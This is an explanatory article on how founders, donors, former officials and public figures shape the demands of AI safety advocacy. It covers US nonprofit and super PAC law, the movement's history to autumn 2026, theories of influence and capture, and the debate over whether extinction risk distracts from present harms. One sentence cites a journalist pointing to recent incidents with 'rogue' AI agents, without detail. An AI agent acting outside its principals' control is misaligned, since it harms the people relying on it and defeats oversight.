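# How political and philanthropic figures shape the agenda of AI safety advocacy

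## Who founds, funds and speaks for AI safety advocacy

AI safety advocacy is organised work to change law, company conduct or public opinion so as to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The harms range from cyberattacks to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, known as existential risk. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) lists private talks with decision-makers, media campaigns, submissions to government inquiries, boycotts, strikes and the founding of new fields as forms of advocacy. A small number of people have strongly influenced what advocates ask for, how they speak and which institutions they build. Most of these people work in the United States, where the leading AI companies are.

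Technical safety research is separate from advocacy, although researchers and advocates often work in the same building. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the history of that research and defines its aim as preventing AI from posing risks morally comparable to human extinction, or worse. A researcher might design a test that detects dangerous models, and an advocate might then try to persuade a legislature to require it. Some organisations have moved from one activity to the other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, began with technical research and turned towards policy and communications in mid-2023, according to its staff in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

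Company lobbying is harder to separate from advocacy. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, also ask governments for laws, sometimes the same ones advocates want. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes as chief executive of one such lab, Anthropic, and warns that political institutions move far too slowly for a technology that in four years went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. An advocacy group could have published the same warning, but Anthropic's proposals count here as company lobbying, whatever their merit, because Anthropic sells the product and would be subject to the rules.

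### Four kinds of figure

The founders of AI safety groups decide which dangers to warn about and what to demand, and then hire people who broadly agree. Examples include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI in 2000, and Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022.

Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, are among the best-known donors. They give through a foundation called Good Ventures, and Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, advises them on where to give. Some donors are also founders. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, co-founded two institutes.

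Former officials know the people who draft bills and have some sense of when a bill can still change. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group. Opponents of AI safety advocacy also recruit former officials. David Sacks, who served in the Trump administration, is a prominent critic of slowing AI down.

Politicians, religious leaders and entertainers bring attention to AI safety advocacy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, published a statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Its signatories included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Serving politicians can also push for policy, as Senator Bernie Sanders has done in calling for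 a forced pause and for making the most advanced AI illegal. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described his position as the more extreme alternative to what the companies were offering.

### Effective altruism

Much of the early money and many of the early staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where giving does most good. *Frequent questions & honest objections*, on the movement's website, describes EA as both a research field and a practical movement. Two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, founded its central organisation in 2012. Effective altruists compare causes before they give, and they favour large problems that few others work on. AI ranked near the top by those criteria. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation.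 Longtermists, who hold that future people matter greatly, also count future generations. Open Philanthropy gave money on this reasoning, as did Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund in 2022. The fund dissolved after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a typical path for staff: a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the web forums, decides on a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job at an AI company. Others went into universities and policy organisations. Many have since dropped the EA label, and *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety.

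Much of the criticism of this common origin comes from researchers and campaigners in AI ethics, who stress harms that AI systems already cause. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the movement leaves harms to particular groups, such as Black people, out of what it counts as catastrophe, and that frontier developers' safety frameworks repeat the omission. It also cites Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who connect the movement's ideas to the eugenics tradition. That connection does little to show whether the risks the movement warns about are real. The criticism of what counts as catastrophe is stronger, because few people took part in that early decision and it affects which projects are funded years later.

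### The legal forms

Wealthy Americans who want to influence AI policy can act through several kinds of organisation, and their choice determines how their money may be used and whether the public learns who gave it.

Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code covers charities, whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, explains that these charities may not campaign for or against candidates, and that the law divides them into private foundations and public charities. A private foundation, such as Good Ventures, gets its money from few sources and faces the stricter rules. It owes a 20% tax on anything it spends on lobbying, and a further 100% if it doesn't correct the mistake in time. The IRS, the federal tax authority, lists an exception for nonpartisan analysis, study and research, which is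 one reason foundation money so often goes to reports and fellowships. Anyone can look up a foundation's substantial donors.

Public charities may do a limited amount of lobbying. Those that choose a numerical test can spend 20% of their first $500,000 on it, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $5 million can therefore spend $400,000, of which at most $100,000 may go on appeals to the general public. According to Chung, fewer than 2% of eligible charities have chosen this test. The others must keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of what they do, and no rule sets the threshold. The definition of lobbying excludes testimony that a legislature has officially requested and contact with government agencies on matters other than legislation, so a charity can advise an agency on how to test AI models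 without this counting as lobbying. Public charities give the IRS the names of their large donors, but the published copies of their filings omit those names.

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, has far more freedom than a charity. The IRS allows it to make lobbying its sole or primary activity, and to campaign in elections as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. That limit is also vague. The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013, which drew a record number of comments, but it never finalised them, and Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones. Since 2020 these groups have had to tell the IRS the size of each large gift but not the giver's name, which they must still keep on file. Some organisations run one body of each type. The Center for AI Safety, for example, is a charity with a separate Action Fund that lobbies.

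Super PACs grew out of two court rulings in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains that they may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. They must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but if a donor is a 501(c)(4), the disclosure may name only that group and not the people who fund it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the AI industry's supporters were the first in the debate over AI regulation to use super PACs on a large scale. Their network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and advocates of regulation have since formed rival committees.

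Of these types of organization, foundations are the most open about their donors and are allowed the least political activity. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit and does not have to disclose its donors to the public.

### From the first institutes to the autumn of 2026

AI safety advocacy began with private money. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, with funding from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the launch of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Tallinn's other institute, to 2013, along with closer ties with effective altruism. The Future of Life Institute followed in 2014. Its January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI that, by Belfield's count, more than 8,000 people signed. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017, produced a set of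 principles for AI research. These early efforts were aimed mainly at scientists and companies. Congress took little interest; *After a decade of failed bills and resignations, Washington discovers it cares* (Gioino, 2026) notes that a 2017 bill to study AI did not pass.

The audience for AI safety advocacy grew much larger within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, which leaders of the major AI companies signed. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer then held nine closed forums on AI. Of the 108 attendees, 44 came from industry, more than from academia and civil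 society combined. In October President Biden signed an executive order requiring the largest developers to share safety test results with the government, and in November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit.

This prominence produced meetings and executive action but no federal statute. Gioino found that the forums never led to a bill, and President Trump rescinded the executive order after 14 months. Transformer describes this behind-the-scenes work by experts as an "inside game" whose successes are fragile. Some activists chose public protest instead: groups such as PauseAI held demonstrations, a handful of people went on hunger strike in 2025, and a crowd rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* opens with that rally and argues for a broader base. The writer Anton Leicht, however, argued that a mass movement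 would confuse the policy debate with unworkable proposals and associate careful organisations with cranks.

The break came in September 2026, and none of the four kinds of figure caused it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 100 million views within days. Coxon was at least the fifth insider in three years to give such a warning. Geoffrey Hinton, a far more famous scientist, had left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk, and no legislation resulted, so the messenger's fame explains rather little. It is not settled why this time was different. Gioino points to Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and publicly backed Coxon within hours while still employed there. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, gives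 more weight to recent incidents with "rogue" AI agents and to people's own experience of using agents. Both are journalists' judgements from that week, and both factors may have mattered.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower frontier AI development. Within nine hours the heads of three rival labs, Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had endorsed it. Berkowitz said it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the regulated companies. President Trump resisted a slowdown.

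Advocates did not want to leave the matter to the companies either. On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a letter asking for binding safety standards set by government, compulsory independent audits of AI models, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included consumer groups and the conservative Institute for Family Studies alongside the older AI safety organisations. But the letter treats protecting children from chatbots as an addition to its minimum demands, which lends some support to the complaint about scope. Members of both houses put forward bills on frontier AI that autumn, but none had become law by early December.

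The main organisations have several donors in common, but their demands run from compulsory audits to a halt.

| Organisation | Founders | Principal funders | Legal form | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Individual donors, among them Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain | 501(c)(3) | Build no AI that could cause extinction until there is justified confidence in a good outcome |
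| Future of Life Institute | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others | Vitalik Buterin; in its early years, Elon Musk | 501(c)(3) | No superintelligence without scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang | Coefficient Giving | 501(c)(3), with a 501(c)(4) arm | Binding government standards and independent audits |
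| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Brad Carson, with others | No duty to name donors publicly | 501(c)(4) | Binding government standards, independent audits and no override of stronger state laws |
| PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma | Private donors | Dutch non-profit foundation, with a separate US non-profit | A pause in the development of the most powerful AI |
| Coefficient Giving | Holden Karnofsky, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Moskovitz and Tuna, through Good Ventures | Grant-maker and adviser to Good Ventures, a private foundation | No single demand; it funds research, training and policy groups |

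## Influence, agenda control and capture: how to tell them apart

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute have both taken money from Vitalik Buterin, yet their main demands differ. A list of donors shows who could have shaped an organisation's demands, but not whether anyone did. Critics of AI safety advocacy often treat three accusations as one: that its patrons have influence, that they control the agenda, and that they have captured the movement. Each accusation needs its own evidence, and influence is much easier to show than capture.

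### Influence

A patron may be a donor, a founder, a former official or a famous supporter. Patrons influence an organisation when it acts differently than it would have without them, and no threat explains the difference. The condition about threats comes from the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz. Their paper *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) reserves the word "power" for cases where two parties want different things and one gives way for fear of losing something it values more. A young man who obeys his rich uncle because he admires wealthy men is under the uncle's influence. If he obeys to protect his inheritance, the uncle has power over him. His behaviour looks the same either way, and Bachrach and Baratz concede that even the nephew may not be able to say why he obeys. People who live on grants may likewise be unable to say whether they follow a funder out of admiration or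 to protect their funding.

A patron has influence if the organisation would have acted differently with another patron or with none. Nearly every grant meets this test, since without it the staff would have written fewer reports or none. Agenda-setting is influence over which problems and remedies get attention, but not over what people conclude about them. A donor who pays for ten reports on AI-designed pathogens sets an agenda, even if half the reports find that the danger is small.

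### Agenda control

Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, in the 1950s by looking at whose preferences prevailed when people openly disagreed. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz replied that this method misses a second form of power, which people exercise by upholding values and procedures that keep an issue out of public view. The better they do this, the harder it is to connect them with any particular decision. For instance, the mayor of New Haven worked with a citizens' commission that never vetoed his proposals. Dahl concluded that the commission was nearly powerless, but Bachrach and Baratz thought it might equally be so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike.

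Agenda control is the power to keep an organisation or field from considering a problem or remedy. For example, a think tank's only large donor might care about engineered pandemics. If the staff never propose a project on biased hiring software because they expect it would lose them the next grant, the donor controls part of the agenda without ever having objected to such a project.

The test for agenda control has to be narrower than the one for influence, because every organisation ignores most of the world's problems. Someone must have wanted to raise a demand that the organisation would have considered with a different patron but did not consider with this one. Relevant evidence would include rejected proposals, early drafts, the recollections of former staff, and any change in the organisation's subjects after a funder leaves. Geoffrey Debnam objected in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975)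 that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to separate covert control from a general bias in how a community works, which may be nobody's doing. Requiring a person who wanted to raise the matter answers part of this objection, but it leaves out cases where the idea never occurred to anyone.

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes asked whether it is not "the supreme and most insidious exercise of power" to shape people's wants so that they have no grievances, a question quoted in *The Nature of Political Power*, a textbook chapter by David Hubert. Suppose a student first learns about AI safety in a reading group that a donor pays for, comes to believe that extinction is the main problem, and ten years later asks Congress for exactly what the donor wants. Nobody has threatened the student or turned down a proposal. The test is whether the student would now want something else if a different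 patron had paid for the introduction. Hardly anyone can run this test, and a positive result would prove less than it seems to, since all teaching changes what people want and the arguments may simply have been good. Lukes had in mind people who come to act against their own interests. His idea fits the fear of extinction badly, because advocates have the same interest in survival as everyone else. It may better fit their views about which remedies are realistic.

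### Capture

The most exact accounts of capture come from the study of regulation. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a definition by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. Under this definition, regulation is captured when the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly shifts it away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Applying the definition requires first deciding what the public interest is. Capture is easier to judge in advocacy organisations because they publish their purposes. An advocacy organisation is captured when it shifts lastingly away from its stated purpose and towards an outsider's interests. The outsider's intent matters less than an industry's does in regulation, since staff can drift towards a donor who has asked for nothing. Capture is partisan when it benefits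 a political party.

The question should be whether the organisation would, over several years, have demanded more of what its purpose requires if its patron had supported that purpose but lacked the suspect interest. If a group sets out to win compulsory audits of AI models, accepts money from a large shareholder in an AI company, and later asks only for voluntary reports, the change looks bad. But the group may have decided that compulsory audits could not pass. If similar groups without such a donor softened their demands in the same year, the donor probably explains little.

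Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture far too readily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to come round to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it contains only an interested man's prediction. Similarly, a donor's memo about the changes a grant should produce shows what the donor hoped for, and what happened still has to be established separately. A bad policy doesn't prove capture either. Carpenter made this point about inefficient regulation in ProMarket, and it applies equally to an unwise demand by an advocacy group.

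### Funding people who already agree

Suppose a donor who fears extinction gives unconditional funding to a group that already feared it. The group's demands don't change, so the donor hasn't captured it. The donor hasn't controlled its agenda either, unless someone in the group wanted to work on another problem. *Decisions and Nondecisions* defines a power relation as requiring disagreement, so the donor and the group don't have one. The donor still has influence, because the group can now hire lobbyists and put its demands to far more people.

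The effect on a whole field can be large. Suppose 100 people would like to start AI policy groups, half worried mainly about extinction and half about present harms such as discrimination and job loss. Existing funders pay for ten groups of each kind. A new donor then pays for thirty more, all focused on extinction. The groups concerned with present harms fall from half of the field to a fifth, although there are still ten of them and nobody has changed their mind. If a Senate committee invites ten witnesses in proportion to the field, two will now come from those groups instead of five.

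In this example, asking what each group would have demanded with a different patron reveals no problem, because the donor's choice affected which groups exist. The question has to be about the whole field: which groups would exist, and how large would they be, if the same money had come from someone with other priorities? A funder can narrow the field further by favouring moderate or professional work, which is known as channelling. The example also separates two complaints that critics often make together, about lost money and lost share. The groups working on present harms have lost no money, but their share of the total has fallen, which hurts them only where what they want is in fixed supply, as the witness seats are.

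Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that a field's boundaries also affect whom outsiders treat as experts and include in political discussions. They think many AI safety researchers would, if asked, accept a broad definition on which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. In practice, the same researchers often speak as if the field were about catastrophic risks from future systems, which makes work on bias or privacy look marginal even though it fits the broad definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to adopt the broad definition and bring both kinds of researcher into political discussions. Donors may have encouraged the narrow usage, but habit would produce it as well, which is the ambiguity Debnam complained about.

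### Does concern with extinction crowd out present harms?

The best-known accusation against the donors dates from October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Chuck Schumer's main allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

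Two computer scientists made most of the argument about priorities. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said this might happen because Congress has so little time for technology that "we get one shot" before it stops paying attention. Much of the accusation depends on this claim that attention is in fixed supply.

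Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy said it funded many groups that did not share its concerns about catastrophe. RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, said analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Politico also described an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but that it did not expect them to hold any particular worldview.

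The report is good evidence of influence. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, wrote that he had shared a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers, and Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The 2022 document also suggests some selection. The report is much weaker evidence of agenda control. It describes who worked where and what critics feared would result, but gives no example of a fellow holding back a bill or hearing on present harms. Heinrich's and Richard Blumenthal's offices said the senators made their own decisions, and Young's said its fellow did little work on AI.

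Denials cannot settle the matter either. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, said it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. That may well be true, but the Center could say it just as sincerely if its researchers had learned to avoid subjects that didn't interest the donor. Comparing the bills that offices with and without fellows worked on, before and after the fellows arrived, would be more informative than what the two sides told Politico.

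The events that followed fit the accusation only in part. President Biden's executive order, signed the same month, covered discrimination, privacy and job losses as well as safety tests. Within weeks, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But at the British summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers. Congress created no licensing regime, and it had more than one chance to legislate, since members of both houses were still proposing AI bills three years later.

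### The dispute among researchers

The quarrel had already spread through universities and journals by the time of the Politico report. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Researchers call this the distraction argument. As *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) presents it, a focus on improbable catastrophes takes talent, money and attention away from harms that fall disproportionately on marginalised communities, and delays justice for those communities until the speculative risks have been dealt with.

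Roytburg and Miller measured how far apart the two sides are, using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, but did not try to decide whether the argument is right. About 83% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. The divide may be less sharp than this suggests, because they classified authors by keywords and put about half of those with two or more papers in a mixed category. A divide also does not establish diversion, since the two groups could have little contact and both be growing.

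Safety and ethics research were both growing. *Whose Safety?* counted papers at ten conferences and found that safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Over the same years, ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed roughly steady, between 5% and 7%. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, where most researchers publish, the ethics share slipped to 4.2%. This resembles the example of the hundred founders, except that the conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number of places was not fixed. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Fear of extinction may have drawn people into safety research, but most of their papers were about other topics, such as how models work internally.

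*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the distraction argument. For each effect that critics allege, it examines whether the effect is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone from present harms. Critics say, for example, that such talk has increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk had brought in money, critics would still need to show that the money reduced work on present harms. The paper acknowledges that technology executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from those harms, but this is a complaint about company lobbying, and most AI safety advocates share it.

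### Experiments on public opinion

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument on the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient one after seeing the results. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

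Three groups of participants each read five headlines with a few lines of text, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected these ratings.

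| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not comparable | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not comparable | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

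Significance here is adjusted for the large number of hypotheses. The extinction headlines made people more likely to believe that AI could cause existential harm, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harm. In the June experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it, whichever headlines they had read.

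Only one result favours the critics, a drop of 0.42 points in May, and it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger June experiment did not reproduce it, and the June figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop of that size. But the experiments differed. Half of the May sample was British, and each participant in May rated one statement of each kind, while those in June rated all of them.

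Some readers have overstated the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The careful wording is right, because someone can give every harm in the survey a ten, whereas a senator cannot attend two hearings at once, a foundation can spend its budget only once, and a newspaper has one front page. Venkatasubramanian was worried about this kind of scarcity. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for some rankings, which do force a choice, but their published test of the distraction argument uses the ratings. Even a ranking would have shown only what members of the public think after reading five headlines, and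 nothing about legislators' time, grants or news space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar view, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) observe that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation. This is another reason to doubt that crowding out works through the public, since a message that moves few people is unlikely to use up their concern. Such a message could still succeed with a few dozen staffers and programme officers, the people the Politico report was about. The distraction argument therefore looks weak as a claim about public opinion and remains unproven as a claim about Congress or foundations. Separately, donors can tilt the field through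 what they choose to fund, even if nobody is distracted.

### Joint demands with other groups

AI safety advocates have more recently replied that they now campaign together with groups devoted to present harms. For example, more than half of the twenty organisations that signed the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, work mainly on other subjects. Consumer Reports tests products, Common Sense Media advises parents on what their children watch and use, and Common Cause campaigns on elections and government ethics. No trade union signed, although job losses are among the effects of AI that worry the public most.

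The new partners have widened the safety groups' agenda only if the safety groups would have demanded something different without them. The demands would probably have been much the same. The letter's main demands concern advanced AI, and it does not mention jobs, discrimination or privacy. On this evidence, the consumer and child-safety groups have endorsed the safety groups' demands and got rather little in return. The exception is the demand that Congress leave stronger state laws in place, which both sides had reason to make because it would protect state rules on children's chatbots as well as rules on frontier models.

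One letter can't fairly be expected to cover every issue, especially a letter about a framework for frontier AI. The consumer groups may also have signed because they now take catastrophic risk seriously, which would mean that their agenda has widened, not the safety groups'. Better evidence that the safety groups' agenda has widened would be if they spent their own lobbying budgets on, for example, a bill about hiring software when they had no frontier bill to pass and didn't need other groups' support.

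## How donors steer the field

Donors affect what AI safety advocates demand in four main ways: they choose whom to fund, attach conditions to grants, make grantees wary of losing their next grant, and pay for the training and new organisations that produce later advocates. Each has more effect when a group can't easily find money elsewhere, which was the case for years because one donor supplied most of the field's funding.

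That donor began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, which Moskovitz and Tuna started in 2011. The partnership became Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, it spent its first decade learning to give away billions of dollars for Good Ventures, then turned towards supporting other funders too. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that it had given away $7 billion by September 2026, mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. AI is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) sorts its AI grants into visibility (tests and data that reveal what AI systems can do), safeguards (technical and policy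 protections) and capacity (people and institutions).

### Choosing whom to fund

A funder shifts the field without changing anyone's mind when it finds groups that already share its view of the dangers and pays for them to grow, as in the example of the hundred founders.

Donors also steer the field through how they find grantees. Coefficient Giving usually finds its AI grantees through its own research rather than through applications, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's donors. This saves applicants' time but gives groups with unfamiliar ideas fewer chances to make their case. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn has financed since 2019, takes open applications and asks part-time evaluators to recommend grants. Tallinn's published priorities also include more restrictive measures, such as speed limits on AI, off-switches and veto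 committees, so advocates of a pause can apply to the fund instead.

Tallinn's fund also has selection problems. Its chief administrator admitted in September 2026 that some applications its evaluators had recommended never went through. The fund had also asked nine outside organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. It says their advice is not binding, but established groups now comment on which others should get money, and they may prefer people who think as they do.

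The classic evidence on selection comes from the American civil rights movement. The sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert (1986) combined newspaper records of protest with data on foundation grants to find out who had started the protests, and whether wealthy donors had then co-opted the movement or channelled it. They found that protest came first and outside money followed, according to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides. Jenkins and Eckert argued that foundation money channelled the movement by favouring professional organisations over the local groups that had begun the protests.

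The slides also chart the income of seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. The income of the National Urban League, one of the most moderate, rose so far above the others' that the chart's scale goes up to $16 million, compared with $3.5 million in a second chart that excludes the League. The slides' interpretation is that militancy by radicals increased funding for moderates. If AI safety followed the same pattern, the rallies and hunger strikes of 2025 and 2026 would raise more money for think tanks than for PauseAI.

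The dates are strong evidence that donors did not create the movement, but weaker evidence that they made it more moderate. Donors may have supported groups they already liked, which would change the balance of the movement without changing any organisation. Income is also a poor measure of influence, because lawsuits and job programmes cost more than marches. Protest could also have declined after the 1960s for other reasons, including police repression and the movement's own victories in Congress.

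### Attaching conditions

Conditions on a grant change what the grantee does. The funder says what it will pay for, and the group accepts because nobody else is offering comparable money. The group then hires people for the new project, and they help write its next plan, so a short grant can shape the group's work long after the money ends.

In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis traces a case of donor influence through the archives of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and one of its donors, the American Fund for Public Service. The fund, known as the Garland Fund, spent the inheritance of Charles Garland. Francis coded the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940. Until 1931 the board gave more attention to lynching and mob violence than to labour, education or voting. After that, education received the most attention.

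Garland had told his fund's directors not to control grantees' policies, through conditions or otherwise. The fund's first gifts to the NAACP, in 1922 and 1923, supported its campaign for a federal law against lynching. But in May 1929 the directors stopped taking applications and decided to fund only projects that they or their committees sponsored. One committee then drew up a plan for the NAACP. The first version, at around $300,000, included $10,000 for work against lynching, the smallest amount in the budget. The 1930 version dropped that work and reduced the total to $100,000, for lawsuits over schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing.

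Walter White of the NAACP had delayed sending the draft that Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer, was asking for. When he sent it, he told Ernst that he had followed Ernst's suggestions and had "no pride of authorship". The fund's board approved the plan six to five, and a joint committee of three fund members and two NAACP members oversaw the money. The Depression then destroyed much of the fund's wealth. Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's own lawyer, concentrated what was left on education, in a campaign that led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools.

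Francis calls this "movement capture". One objection is that organisations have to survive, and that the NAACP sensibly went where the money was. Francis accepts part of this but thinks it leaves out the inequality between a poor Black organisation and a white-run fund, and the reluctance in White's letters. The two accounts are compatible, since the decision could have been sensible even if the NAACP would not have made it with a different donor.

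Witt (2022), in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, raises the harder objection that the NAACP's leaders had their own reasons to care about schools. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited its magazine, had asked the fund to pay for a study of unequal schooling some years earlier. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and also sat on the fund's board, had argued that better schools would bring Black workers into the industrial economy. By 1930 the fund's directors had watched most of their labour projects fail and were looking for another way to help workers. Witt also points out that the fund paid barely $30,000 of the $100,000 it had promised.

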